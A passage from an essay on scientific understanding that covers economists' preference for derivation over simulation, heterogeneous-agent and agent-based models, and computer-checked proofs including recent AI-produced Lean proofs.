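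Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, agrees with Lenhard that understanding is an ability and that the range of things a person can control is a rough measure of it. Prediction is another measure, and often the only one available for things nobody can interfere with. But someone may be able to control or predict a thing without being able to put what they know into words. For Ylikoski, scientific understanding also requires the ability to explain what one knows to others. By this standard, a modeller with a good feel for a simulation meets part of the requirements for scientific understanding.

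### The feeling of understanding

People also easily overestimate their feel for a model. Kuorikoski (2009), in *Simulation and the Sense of Understanding*, warns that debates about simulation often confuse understanding with the sense of having understood. He wants explicit criteria for what is relevant to an explanation instead of appeals to that sense.

The best-known evidence that people can feel they understand something better than they do comes from experiments that the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published in 2002. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper or a can opener. Then they wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items worked, answered a question that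 required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Along the way, they rated their understanding again.

The ratings dropped sharply, and Ylikoski reports that participants were often shocked by their own ignorance. They were much better at judging how well they knew film plots, procedures like cooking pasta, and facts such as the names of capital cities. Later researchers found the same illusion in experts and in children. Meyers and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, report that explaining an unrelated phenomenon can also expose the illusion. Trying to explain one thing sometimes seems to make people more modest about others, so a lower rating does not always mean that a person has found a particular gap.

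Some of the causes Keil suggested seem likely to affect people who work with simulations. People may mistake what they can see in an object for what they know about it, and a scientist watching an animation of simulated clouds could easily do the same. People also tend to assume that they understand the lower levels of a mechanism once they grasp what it does overall. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* describes a related confusion between knowing how to operate a device and knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. For example, a person who asks how a wireless speaker works may only want to know how to connect a phone to it. This confusion is a particular risk for Lenhard's pragmatic understanding, which starts from being able to operate a model.

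None of these experiments involved simulations, and Ylikoski only hypothesizes that their findings extend to scientists. He argues that scientists have the same minds as everyone else and face a harder task. Participants in the experiments could compare their explanations with an expert's, but scientists doing new research have no expert to consult. Scientists also work in teams, and a scientist's own sense of understanding does not show what colleagues understand.

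Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026) argue in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* that good predictions may make the illusion of understanding worse. In the 1690s Samuel Pepys asked Isaac Newton whether it was most likely to roll at least one six with six dice, at least two with twelve, or at least three with eighteen. Newton correctly calculated that it was the first, whose probability is about 66.5 per cent, compared with 61.9 and 59.7 for the others. He also explained in words why the first was most likely, but that explanation would have produced wrong answers for slightly different versions of the problem. Newton had done the calculation correctly himself, yet his explanation did not provide a reliable way to work out how the answer would change if the problem did.

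Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, replies that incomplete explanations are unavoidable and that scientists who treat every explanation as provisional will be more aware of what they do not know. Heck recommends formal models as a way to uncover illusions, while Shiffrin and colleagues worry that such models strengthen them. Both could be right, because people have to spell out their assumptions when they write a model, much as Rozenblit and Keil's participants had to spell out how a zipper works, but not when they watch a finished model make good predictions. Heck also recommends preregistration, in which researchers record their plans or predictions before they see the results. Before a rerun, a climate modeller could write down how much the 0.44 metres should change and why.

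## Why economists prefer derivation to simulation

Economics students learn to work out with pencil and paper how a result changes when conditions change. In a standard exercise, they calculate how much of an increase in production costs a monopolist, the only seller of a product, will pass on to its customers.

### How a monopolist passes on a cost

Suppose that demand follows a straight line, so that to sell Q units the firm has to charge a price of P = a − bQ. Each unit costs c to make. The firm's profit is

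(P − c)Q = (a − c)Q − bQ²

Profit is highest where selling slightly more would neither raise nor lower it, which means that a − c − 2bQ = 0. The firm therefore makes (a − c)/2b units, and putting this quantity back into the demand line gives

P = (a + c)/2

Half of any cost rise reaches the price, whatever a and b are. (This holds only while c is below a. Above that, no customer will pay what a unit costs, and the firm sells nothing.)

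A reader can also see why the price rises by only half as much as the unit cost, c. To sell one more unit, the firm has to lower the price of all its units, so the revenue from an extra unit, a − 2bQ, falls twice as fast as the price when Q grows. The firm increases production until this extra revenue falls to c. If c rises by 10, the firm cuts production until the extra revenue is 10 higher, which raises the price by only 5.

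A computer could find the best price without any of this, by trying thousands of prices and picking the most profitable.

| a | b | Unit cost | Best price | Best price if the cost rises by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 20 | 60 | 65 |
| 100 | 2 | 20 | 60 | 65 |
| 80 | 0.5 | 30 | 55 | 60 |
| 200 | 4 | 50 | 125 | 130 |

Anyone who compares the last two columns will see that the price always rises by 5. They could reasonably expect the same in a fifth row, but the table does not show why this happens or when it would stop.

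It stops when demand no longer follows a straight line. Suppose instead that a price rise of 1 per cent always reduces sales by about ε per cent, where ε, the elasticity of demand, is a fixed number above 1. The revenue from an extra unit is now P(1 − 1/ε), and setting it equal to c gives

P = cε/(ε − 1)

With an elasticity of 1.5 and a cost of 20, the price is 60, the same as in the first row of the table. But if the cost rises to 30, the price goes up to 90 instead of 65. The two derivations start from the same condition, that the revenue from an extra unit equals its cost, and they part at the next step. On the straight line, this revenue falls twice as fast as the price, while with constant elasticity it is a fixed share of the price, in this case a third. One formula covers both:

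change in price per unit change in cost = 1/(2 + QP″/P′)

Here P′ is the slope of the demand curve and P″ is the rate at which the slope changes. If the demand curve is a straight line, P″ is zero and the expression equals one half.

### Computation and simulation

In *Computing the Perfect Model*, Lehtinen and Kuorikoski (2007) ask why economists so seldom simulate the people whose choices make up a market. They report that economists generally want an analytic solution before they accept a model as a contribution to theory. Yet simulation seems a natural way to find out what many different people would do together, since economic theory gives individuals fairly simple rules and economists can usually describe exactly the institutions in which people trade.

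Lehtinen and Kuorikoski use "simulation" more narrowly than most writers. For them, a simulation in economics imitates an economic system by creating a society of artificial agents, and its value depends on how well it imitates that system. Computation means using a machine to work out what follows from an existing mathematical model. The table of monopoly prices is a computation. A simulation would have a seller who does not know the demand curve try out prices on a crowd of artificial customers.

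Economists readily accept computation. For example, they study the effects of taxes with computable general equilibrium models, which have too many equations to solve by hand. They assume that the economy will be in equilibrium, a state in which nobody could gain by changing only their own behaviour, and the computer looks for that state. In an agent-based model, the agents follow their rules, and the economy may or may not reach an equilibrium.

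To find out how rare simulation was, Lehtinen and Kuorikoski searched the five most prestigious economics journals for papers with "simulation" in the title. They found 47 in one database and 112 in another. Many of these papers were about statistical methods and did not simulate an economy. Many also dated from the 1960s, when simulation was new, and there was no upward trend, so they doubt that economists just need time to get used to simulation. They acknowledge that the journals may have published many more simulations under other titles, but they infer that economists were reluctant to advertise them.

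Theorems became more common in economics even as computers became vastly cheaper. In *Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance*, Axtell and Farmer (2025) counted the theorems and other formal propositions in one issue of the *American Economic Review* per decade. They found none in January 1946, 6 in January 1976, 20 in January 1996 and 45 in January 2016. They call the measure crude, but economists evidently did not replace proofs with computers.

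Research on the Condorcet paradox is a specific example. The paradox arises when one majority of voters prefers A to B, another prefers B to C and a third prefers C to A. Researchers have studied how often this is likely to happen, some by simulating elections and others by deriving formulas. According to Lehtinen and Kuorikoski, most papers based on simulation appeared in political science journals, while those based on derivation appeared in economics journals or in journals devoted to formal methods. William Gehrlein started with simulations and later switched to derivation.

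### An artificial stock market

Lehtinen and Kuorikoski illustrate what economists could do more often with a simulated stock market that Blake LeBaron, Brian Arthur and Richard Palmer published in 1999. Traders in this market can buy a safe bond, which pays a fixed amount, or a risky stock, whose payments vary at random but tend to stay close to their recent level. The stock's price depends on what the traders do.

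LeBaron and colleagues first derived a benchmark on paper. They assumed that all traders were equally averse to risk, which let them treat the whole market as one representative trader, and found an equilibrium in which everyone's forecasts are the best possible given everyone else's. Then they simulated traders who have to learn. Each trader has a private collection of forecasting rules, some based on the stock's payments and some on patterns in its past price. The trader tracks how accurate the rules are, combines them into new ones and periodically throws out the worst.

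The market ended up close to the benchmark when the traders revised their rules slowly, but it never settled down when they revised them quickly. It then developed several features of real markets that the standard theory has trouble explaining: turbulent days tended to follow turbulent days, trading was heavier when prices moved more, and past prices helped slightly in predicting future ones. LeBaron and colleagues emphasised that a single parameter, the speed of learning, caused the difference between the two outcomes.

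The slow case gives a reason to trust the program, since it agrees with a result the researchers had derived independently. Comparing slow and fast learning also gives a little understanding, because it shows that the speed of learning changes the outcome. But nobody derived the speed at which the market stops settling down, or proved that fast learning is what causes turbulence in real markets. Humphreys, quoted by Lehtinen and Kuorikoski, warns that agent-based modellers usually look for conditions sufficient to produce a pattern, not for necessary ones, so that "a misplaced sense of understanding is always a danger".

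Lehtinen and Kuorikoski think the popularity of evolutionary game theory is evidence against the idea that economists dislike such models because the traders are not fully rational. Players in evolutionary game theory may follow crude rules that spread if they succeed, yet economists have welcomed the field, apparently because they can still prove theorems about it.

### The perfect model

Lehtinen and Kuorikoski suggest that economists are guided by the ideal of a perfect model. Such a model captures the most important economic relationships in a form simple enough to solve analytically, and leaves out or idealises everything else. It is not meant to match the world in every detail, unlike the perfect model that philosophers have imagined for physics. When economists call their subject exact, they are referring to its reasoning rather than its numbers.

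Economists more often want to know the direction of an effect, such as whether a price rises or falls when a cost goes up, than its exact size. They call this analysis comparative statics. They have good reason to care less about the numbers, because economics has no constants of nature. An elasticity of demand for coffee measured to five decimal places would soon be out of date. A simulation produces only numbers, so the economist has to infer the direction from many of them.

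The ideal also affects how economists criticise one another. Every economic model makes unrealistic assumptions, and these are easy to point out. Lehtinen and Kuorikoski describe an unwritten rule that a critic must also supply a new formal model with a more realistic assumption and show whether the conclusion changes. Over time, economists build up families of similar models. Lehtinen and Kuorikoski regard this as a collective test of robustness, meaning whether a result holds when assumptions, parameters or methods change. Economists themselves do not usually describe it that way.

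The price rises with cost in both monopoly models, but it rises by half as much as cost under only one of the two demand curves. The general formula covers far more cases than these two. Its denominator is positive wherever profit is at a true peak, so it shows, as no table could, that the price rises with cost for every smooth demand curve on which the firm has a best price.

The economist Kenneth Judd has argued that this emphasis on robustness should favour simulation, since changing a number in a program and running it again is usually easier than solving a new model. Lehtinen and Kuorikoski suggest that economists are unmoved because this advantage mainly concerns parameter values, and economists already think a result that depends on exact parameter values is not worth taking seriously. They are more interested in what happens when a model includes different variables or connects them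 differently.

The other reason is that analytic results can be reused in other models. An economist can take the condition that extra revenue equals extra cost from the monopoly model and use it in a model of trade or taxation, where its symbols mean the same thing. Researchers rarely build on each other's simulation results in this way, partly because there are no standard programs or techniques. This is a practical disadvantage that better software could reduce, as Lehtinen and Kuorikoski recognise.

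Portability can also become an end in itself. One of the two authors was taught in a graduate course that the main use of a famous theorem about market efficiency is to predict how other models will behave. If a model meets most but not all of the theorem's conditions, its equilibria will probably be inefficient. The course never discussed whether we can learn anything interesting about the world from the theorem.

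### Objections to computer proofs and black boxes

Economists also say that a simulation does not prove anything. Lehtinen and Kuorikoski find this odd, because a program is a kind of logical argument, though a very long and tedious one, and mathematicians have accepted a computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem that no person can check in full. They agree that programs are harder to check in practice. Two programming errors can cancel each other out and stay hidden for years. Programmers do not share a vocabulary for naming variables, most economists have little training in programming, and referees do not routinely inspect code. Lehtinen and Kuorikoski therefore think the scepticism is partly justified, but they blame the lack of a tradition of checking code rather than simulation itself.

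A related complaint is that simulations provide only examples. Each run covers one combination of parameter values, and an untried combination might give a very different result. Lehtinen and Kuorikoski reply that if a table of results contains essentially the same information as a formula, the formula's only advantage is that it is easier to take in.

A large enough table of computed prices for straight-line demand could include any price that the formula (a + c)/2 would give. But it would not show the step at which the straight line mattered, so it would not help anyone predict what happens with a different curve. Lehtinen and Kuorikoski come close to this point when they note that, unlike a set of simulation runs, a theorem normally comes with a statement of the conditions under which it holds.

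Many economists sum up their doubts about simulation by calling the computer a black box, meaning that its inputs and outputs are known but its workings are not. They can't be objecting to black boxes in general, because applied economists use statistical software every day without knowing how it works inside, and one respected theory of consumer choice deliberately treats the mind as a black box and is based only on what people buy. Lehtinen and Kuorikoski distinguish two things the complaint might mean.

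Calling a simulation opaque might mean that nobody can tell which part of it is responsible for a result, since different settings can produce the same output. Lehtinen and Kuorikoski answer that researchers can find out by rerunning the program with one setting changed at a time. This method can miss effects that appear only when two things change together, as the invented example of two climate schemes illustrates. They accept that such interactions make the work much harder, but point out that they also make a neat analytic solution unlikely.

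Economists might also object that even if researchers find out what is responsible for a simulation's result, they find out in the wrong way. According to Lehtinen and Kuorikoski, many economists think "you can understand a result only if you can deduce it yourself". On this view, understanding consists of working through the derivation. If a computer adds up the decisions of a thousand traders, the economist has skipped the step that would have provided the insight, and no amount of testing afterwards can replace it.

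Lehtinen and Kuorikoski's main conclusion depends on separating these two complaints. Simulations have many problems as evidence, but analytic models have similar ones, and they judge that the problems are not severe enough to justify rejecting simulation. Doubts about reliability leave "a residuum of resistance" unexplained, which they attribute to economists' idea of what understanding is.

### Kitcher and explanation by unification

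The philosopher Philip Kitcher's theory of explanation fits this idea closely. He holds that science explains by unifying, and that scientists make progress when they can derive descriptions of more phenomena from fewer patterns of argument, which are templates with gaps to fill in. For example, an economist might write down what people want and what limits them, assume that they choose the best option available, and solve for the equilibrium. Economists use this same template to explain monopoly prices and have extended it to many subjects outside traditional economics.

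Kitcher's theory also covers what it takes for an individual to understand a theory. Students often know all the basic statements of a theory but cannot do the exercises at the end of the chapter. For Kitcher, they do not properly understand the theory until they have absorbed its patterns of argument and can use them. Lehtinen and Kuorikoski think this describes both how economists teach and what the leading journals publish. By this standard, an economist who leaves the derivation to a machine is no longer doing economics.

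Lehtinen and Kuorikoski stress that they are only describing this view. They "in no way endorse" Kitcher's theory as an account of what good science should be, and they do not want to use it to defend mainstream economics. They think economists' view of progress makes it unnecessarily hard to learn from simulations.

If understanding a result involves being able to say how it would differ in changed cases, the monopoly derivation provides a great deal of understanding, which explains its appeal without reference to professional custom. But this doesn't mean economists must do the derivation themselves, since a student who reads it carefully can predict the effect of a new demand curve as well as one who worked it out alone. Nor does it count against simulating the stock market with learning traders, because the alternative to that simulation was a model with identical traders rather than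 a better derivation.

### Replies to Lehtinen and Kuorikoski

Lehtinen and Kuorikoski argue by elimination, which is a weakness. They find the usual objections insufficient and conclude that a view of understanding must account for the rest, but they did not survey economists, and other explanations are possible. *Why Agent-Based Modeling Never Happened in Economics* (2022), a post on the blog Economist Writing Every Day, attributes the split to the absence of equilibria in agent-based models and to their untidy predictions. Economists are used to a clear path from a model to data that could refute it, and agent-based models often do not provide one. This complaint is about testing rather than understanding, but the two explanations are compatible because economists both derive equilibria and compare them with data.

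*The Epistemology of Simulation, Computation and Dynamics in Economics* (Velupillai and Zambelli, 2010) rejects the claim that economists avoid simulation and objects to much of the mathematics in Lehtinen and Kuorikoski's paper. A heavily revised version, *Simulation, computation and dynamics in economics* (2015), no longer mentions Lehtinen and Kuorikoski but disputes statements worded like theirs.

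One of these statements concerns expectations. What I should do depends on what I think you will do, which depends on what you think I will do, and so on forever. Lehtinen and Kuorikoski write that an equilibrium ends this regress. They also write that computers cannot model the regress because they are based on constructive mathematics, which accepts a proof that something exists only if the proof includes a method for finding it. Velupillai and Zambelli reply that ordinary computers are based on the theory of computable functions instead, and that both kinds of mathematics can deal with the regress.

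They appear to be right. Suppose a second firm enters the monopolist's market, with a at 100, b at 1 and both firms' costs at 20. Each firm finds its best output by subtracting the other's output from 80 and halving the result. If the first firm expects its rival to make nothing, it should make 40. If the rival expects 40, it should make 20, to which the best response is 30, then 25, then 27.5. The outputs converge to about 26.67, a fixed point where each firm's output is the best response to the other's. A computer can get as close to it as anyone likes in a few dozen steps.

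Velupillai and Zambelli's more serious criticism is about larger models, which are not always so well behaved. The standard proofs that a whole economy has an equilibrium don't provide a way to find it. In 1967 Herbert Scarf published a method for computing equilibria that searches a finer and finer grid of prices, but he wrote that there was no assurance that the prices it finds are close to a true equilibrium. Those prices may still nearly balance supply and demand, which could be enough for practical purposes. Even so, the lack of assurance undermines the contrast from which Lehtinen and Kuorikoski start, because they describe successful computation as faithful to an underlying mathematical model, and nobody can guarantee that in this case.

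Velupillai and Zambelli also deny that programs are harder to check than proofs. They cite a theorem about differential equations that Henri Dulac published in 1923. Mathematicians did not correct the errors in his proof until more than half a century later. The example shows that people can overlook mistakes in a proof for decades, but one case is not enough to establish whether mistakes are more common in proofs or in programs.

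Velupillai and Zambelli conclude that "economists have never shunned simulation", although they add that economists may have misused it. Their disagreement with Lehtinen and Kuorikoski is partly about words. Velupillai and Zambelli treat every simulation of a changing system as a computation, so they count any economist who computes how an economy develops over time as evidence for their view. Lehtinen and Kuorikoski would call much of the same work computation and say that economists accept it for that reason.

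In *Simulation and Economic Methodology* (2019), Marcel Boumans argues that if simulation is becoming the dominant research practice in economics, the idea of explanation will have to change as well. Philosophers used to model explanation on deduction from laws, which shows why something happened. Explanations based on simulations instead show what would happen if something were different. Boumans thinks they can be rigorous without realistic assumptions or an analytic solution, if researchers agree on new rules for building and validating models. For validation, he suggests a Turing test, named after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether people can tell its answers from a human's.

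An economic model would presumably pass the test if experts could not distinguish its output from real data. Passing would be a reason to trust the model for some purposes, but a model that gets the right patterns for the wrong reasons could also fool experts. The contrast between the two kinds of question is also less sharp than Boumans makes it. A good explanation of why the monopolist passes on half of a cost rise is valuable largely because it lets us answer many questions about what would happen under other conditions.

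### Computation in economics today

The clearest challenge to a strict division between computation and simulation appeared nine years before Lehtinen and Kuorikoski wrote. *Income and Wealth Heterogeneity in the Macroeconomy* (1998), by Per Krusell and Anthony Smith, studies an economy in which people lose and find jobs at random and cannot fully insure themselves, so they end up with different amounts of wealth. To decide how much to save, they need to forecast wages and interest rates, which depend on the economy's total capital. Next year's capital depends on how much everyone saves, and so in principle on every person's wealth. Nobody could solve that problem by hand, or even store it exactly on a computer.

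Krusell and Smith guessed that people could manage with much less information. They supposed that everyone forecasts next period's average capital from this period's average alone, using one simple rule for good times and another for bad times. They computed how much people with these forecasts would save, simulated thousands of them over a long period and checked how well the rules predicted capital. Then they adjusted the rules and repeated the process until the forecasts matched the outcomes. The final rules accounted for 99.9998 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of capital. The distribution of wealth hardly mattered for predicting total capital, a finding economists call approximate aggregation.

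The result came from a computer, but there is a simple reason for it. Suppose everybody saves a fixed amount plus the same fraction of their wealth. Taking a thousand pounds from one person and giving it to another then leaves total saving unchanged, so only the total matters. In Krusell and Smith's model, the computed saving decisions are very nearly of this form. The exceptions are mostly poor people, who own too little of the capital to affect the total much. This explanation also suggests when the finding would fail, namely if people who own a lot of the capital saved very different fractions of any extra wealth. (The near-perfect fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because it measures forecasts one period ahead. Small errors can accumulate over longer periods, and Wouter den Haan later proposed stricter tests.)

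Krusell and Smith's paper counts as a computation by Lehtinen and Kuorikoski's standard, because it looks for an equilibrium among rational people. But it finds that equilibrium by creating an artificial society and observing its behavior. The paper appeared in the *Journal of Political Economy*, one of the five journals Lehtinen and Kuorikoski searched, and its title does not contain the word "simulation". Backhouse and Cherrier (2016), who study the history of computing in economics, conjecture that the most profound effect of computers may have been to challenge the boundary between theory and applied work. Krusell and Smith's paper would be hard to place on either side of that boundary.

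Models with many different households have since become a standard part of macroeconomics. In *Monetary Policy According to HANK* (2018), Greg Kaplan, Benjamin Moll and Giovanni Violante used one to study how a cut in interest rates increases spending. In older models with one representative household, almost all of the increase comes directly from lower rates making saving less attractive. In Kaplan and colleagues' model, many households have little ready cash, respond weakly to interest rates and spend much of any extra income. To separate the causes, they computed how households would respond if only interest rates changed, then if only wages changed, and so on. Most of the effect was indirect, with lower rates leading firms to hire more workers, who then spent their wages. They did not derive the size of each part, but the reruns let them break the result into steps they could explain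 in words.

More recently, economists have begun using neural networks to solve such models. In *Deep learning for solving dynamic economic models* (2021), Lilia Maliar, Serguei Maliar and Pablo Winant train a network that takes the state of the economy as input and outputs people's decisions. The theory supplies equations that the best decisions must satisfy. The method simulates the economy, measures how far the network's decisions violate these equations and adjusts the network to reduce the violations. It can handle models with far too many variables for older methods, including a version of Krusell and Smith's model in which the wealth of each of many individuals is a separate input. Economists can test the solution by checking the equations in situations that the network did not train on. But a trained network contains thousands of numbers or more, which are much harder to interpret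 than the four in Krusell and Smith's forecasting rules. An economist can look at those four and start to ask why so few are enough.

All these methods keep the equilibrium and the rational decision-makers. Axtell and Farmer write that agent-based models, which often drop both, are still "not widely used in mainstream economics", and they think it is time for this to change. Their review appeared in the *Journal of Economic Literature*, a leading journal of the American Economic Association, which suggests some acceptance. They compare agent-based modelling to game theory, which took more than 40 years to spread through economics after its founding book came out in 1944. The comparison is encouraging for them, but unlike agent-based modelling, game theory was about as mathematical as the economics of its time.

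One example is Axtell's model of how companies form. Each artificial worker belongs to a team, decides how hard to work and moves if another team looks better. Over time the teams resemble American firms in their sizes, ages and growth rates, with a few giants and many small ones. Early versions, with at most hundreds of thousands of workers, matched only some of the data. A version with as many workers as the United States matched more, including the growth rates. The model also produced realistic economic fluctuations without outside shocks, which suggests that fluctuations don't require them.

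Axtell and Farmer answer the complaint that runs like these prove nothing by describing each run as a "sufficiency theorem", a term they take from the computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. Each run shows that if the agents start in a given state and follow given rules, they will be in a particular new state after a certain number of interactions. They concede that such theorems have limited generality, and recommend many runs with different random events to see how far a result holds. In the same sense, the table of monopoly prices contains eight small theorems, all of which follow from the formula (a + c)/2.

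The number of runs needed can grow very quickly, because agent-based models often have many more parameters than analytic ones. Forecasting is also difficult, because an agent-based model needs a starting state for every household and firm, and economists rarely have such complete data. An ordinary macroeconomic model starts from totals such as national income, which governments publish. If economists invent individual states that add up to the right totals but are inconsistent with each other, the model first goes through an artificial adjustment that spoils the forecast. Axtell and Farmer call this an open problem. Until it is solved, economists have reason to be cautious about agent-based forecasts, regardless of their view of understanding.

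## Mathematical proofs checked by computer rather than by people

Lehtinen and Kuorikoski cited the 1976 computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem in defence of simulation. The proof separates certainty from understanding more clearly than a simulation does, because a correct proof settles a question permanently, whether or not anyone can see why the result is true.

### The four-colour theorem

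Four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that regions sharing a border always differ. Suppose this were false, and take a map that needs a fifth colour and has as few regions as possible. Any map with fewer regions needs at most four colours. If one region had only three neighbours, we could leave it blank, colour the rest with four colours, and then give it a colour that none of its neighbours has. Four colours would then be enough for the whole map, which contradicts the assumption, so the map cannot contain such a region.

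A blank region with four neighbours requires a method that Alfred Kempe published in 1879. The neighbours could be red, blue, green and yellow, in that order around the region. The red neighbour belongs to a chain made up of every region that can be reached from it by passing only through red and green regions. If this chain does not include the green neighbour, swapping red and green throughout the chain turns the red neighbour green and makes red available for the blank region. If the chain does include the green neighbour, the chain and the blank region together form a ring that separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one. A chain of blue and yellow regions that starts from the blue neighbour cannot cross this ring, so swapping blue and yellow in that chain makes blue available.

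Kempe tried to prove that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Every such map has a region with at most five neighbours, and his argument worked when that region had four or fewer. He thought the same method worked for five, but Percy Heawood found the mistake eleven years later.

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, at the University of Illinois, replaced the single region with five neighbours by a list of more than 1,400 larger clusters of regions. They argued by hand, over hundreds of pages, that a smallest counterexample must contain at least one of these clusters, and used a computer to show that it cannot contain any. For each cluster, the program tested whether every possible colouring of the ring of regions around it extended inwards, if necessary after swaps like Kempe's. The largest rings had 14 regions, which four colours can fill in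 199,291 essentially different ways. The computation took over a thousand hours.

The strategy is easy to follow, but it doesn't explain why every cluster on the list passes the test. A person who checked them all would learn only that they pass.

### Tymoczko and Teller

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that accepting the four-color theorem meant changing what counts as a proof. Mathematicians had expected proofs to be convincing, surveyable and capable of being written out in formal logic. Nobody had surveyed the computer's part of Appel and Haken's proof. Mathematicians had only a report that a machine had run and produced a certain output, which Tymoczko considered the same sort of evidence as an experimental result. He imagined Martian mathematicians who trust a genius named Simon so completely that they accept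 "Simon says" as a step in a proof. He thought that appealing to a computer has the same form, although we have better evidence that computers are reliable.

Paul Teller replied in *Computer Proof* (1980) that Tymoczko had confused what a proof is with how people recognise one. Teller argued that people need to survey an argument because they usually have no other way of checking it. Finding another way would change how they check proofs without changing what a proof is.

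Teller seems right about the word "proof". Long hand calculations also rest on the assumption that nobody made a mistake, and mathematicians did not call them experiments. But a reader who surveys a proof may do more than check it, and may also grasp what makes the theorem true. The topologist William Thurston thought people found this understanding lacking in Appel and Haken's work. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), he wrote that the controversy had little to do with doubts about the theorem or the proof, and that people also wanted to understand why the theorem was true. For Thurston, mathematicians succeed when they help people understand mathematics, and proving theorems is only one way of doing that.

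### What a proof assistant checks

Readers of Appel and Haken's proof had to trust a program written for that one problem. A proof assistant, by contrast, is general-purpose software that checks every step of a formally written proof. A small part of the software, called the kernel, does the checking. In HOL Light, one such system, the kernel has only about 400 lines of code.

Suppose a file contains a proof that the square of any even number n is even, and another proof that 6 is even. To derive "6² is even", the proof checker's kernel substitutes 6 for n, confirms that the second proof establishes the required condition "6 is even", and accepts the conclusion. A long proof may contain millions of such steps. The kernel rejects any step that does not follow, regardless of whether a person, a search program or a language model wrote it, or why. A reader who trusts the kernel can therefore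 accept the theorem after reading only its statement and definitions, without following the argument.

In 2005 Georges Gonthier of Microsoft Research, working with Benjamin Werner, completed a formal proof of the four-colour theorem in the proof assistant Coq. It followed a shorter proof from the 1990s, which had 633 clusters to test instead of more than 1,400. Coq checked the reasoning and the correctness of the program that tests the clusters, so nobody has to take that program on trust. Gonthier learned some mathematics from the work, because he could not rely on pictures and had to describe flat maps purely in terms of how their parts connect. But the 633 cases remained, and nobody came closer to seeing why they all pass the test.

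Thomas Hales turned to formal proof because people could not finish checking his work. In 1998 he and Samuel Ferguson proved Kepler's conjecture, that no arrangement of equal balls fills more than π/√18 of space, or about 74 per cent, the density of a greengrocer's stack of oranges. The proof combined about 300 pages of argument with large computer calculations. Twelve referees worked on it for years and reported that they were 99 per cent certain that it was correct. Hales then organised Flyspeck, a project that removed the remaining doubt by completing a formal proof in 2014.

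A kernel cannot check whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, argue that no software can settle this completely. To compare a formal statement with an informal question, a program would need a formal version of the question, and someone would then have to judge whether that version was faithful to the original.

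The theorem proved in Flyspeck differs from the intended one. It says that the density of a packing inside a ball of radius r is at most π/√18 + c/r, but it allows c to differ from one packing to another, whereas the intended version had a single c for all packings. The difference doesn't affect the answer to Kepler's question, because c/r approaches zero for each packing as r grows. It would matter to someone who wanted a single bound on how quickly c/r shrinks for all packings.

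In August 2026 OpenAI released ten proofs in the language of the proof assistant Lean. Kallel and El Louadi measured the files and found 20.6 megabytes of proofs but only 55.6 kilobytes of statements, a ratio of 379 to 1. The statements are harder to read than their length suggests, because they contain 218 definitions of their own in addition to those in Lean's shared library. To be sure of a result, a reader has to compare its definitions with the usual ones.

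One of the ten is a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns how much can be learned about certain infinite groups from the algebras built from them. A critic objected that the groups in the proof lacked a required property, and people were still arguing four weeks later. Kallel and El Louadi hold that reading the statement alone cannot resolve such an objection. This looks mistaken, because the statement is that groups with certain properties exist, and by their own account it defines the disputed property in the standard way. If the other definitions in its 223 lines are also right, the kernel's check of the proof settles the matter, however the groups were built.

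### The Navier–Stokes blow-up

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water move. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI released a proof, checked in Lean, that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In November Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, with heavy use of AI, proved that it can happen without any outside force. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) calls the November paper "technically human-readable". He finds its general strategy broadly clear, though it still needs a proper write-up.

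The strategy uses a symmetry of the equations. If a flow obeys them, so does a copy half the size that moves twice as fast and does everything in a quarter of the time. Imagine a flow that turns into such a copy of itself after one second. The copy makes a still smaller copy a quarter of a second later, the next takes a sixteenth, and so on. All these times add up to

1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3 seconds

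while the speed doubles at every stage, so it grows without limit before 4/3 seconds are over. (The factor need not be two.)

The proof must still show that a flow of this kind exists. It starts with a numerical solution that nearly copies itself, then shows rigorously that an exact one lies close by. A simpler argument of this sort shows that 2 has a square root. Since 1.414² is slightly below 2 and 1.415² is slightly above it, some number between 1.414 and 1.415 must have a square of exactly 2.

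In this case a numerical solution leads to complete certainty, which was not possible with the stepwise pendulum or HadCM3. We can also say why a self-copying flow would blow up, and roughly how fast, but the computed values do not show what in the equations permits such a flow.

Tao gained more insight from a related result. In September, Alpöge and Buckmaster had proved blow-up, with a smooth force, for the Euler equations, which leave out the fluid's internal friction. The Lean files made the result certain, but Tao credits a phone call with Buckmaster for explaining it. Tao (2026) shared the main ideas from the call in a short post. The construction, which extends earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, keeps adding small, rapidly varying ripples to an existing flow. The slower motion amplifies each ripple exponentially until it dominates the flow, just in time for the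 next ripple to start.

### The Unique Games Conjecture

In October 2026 OpenAI released several hundred more results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. A unique game is a puzzle in which each variable takes a label, and each constraint links two variables so that the label of one determines the label of the other. For example, the labels might be the numbers 0 to 6, with addition wrapping round from 6 to 0, and the constraints might be y = x + 2, z = y + 3 and z = x + 5. If all the constraints can hold together, a solution is easy to find by trying each label for x and working out the others. If the last constraint were z = x + 4 instead, at most two of the three could hold.

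The conjecture is that it is NP-hard to distinguish large puzzles in which nearly all the constraints can hold at once from those in which hardly any can. An NP-hard task is at least as hard as every problem in a huge class for which nobody has a fast general method. If the conjecture is true, then for many optimisation problems it is also NP-hard to find even a slightly better approximation than the standard technique provides.

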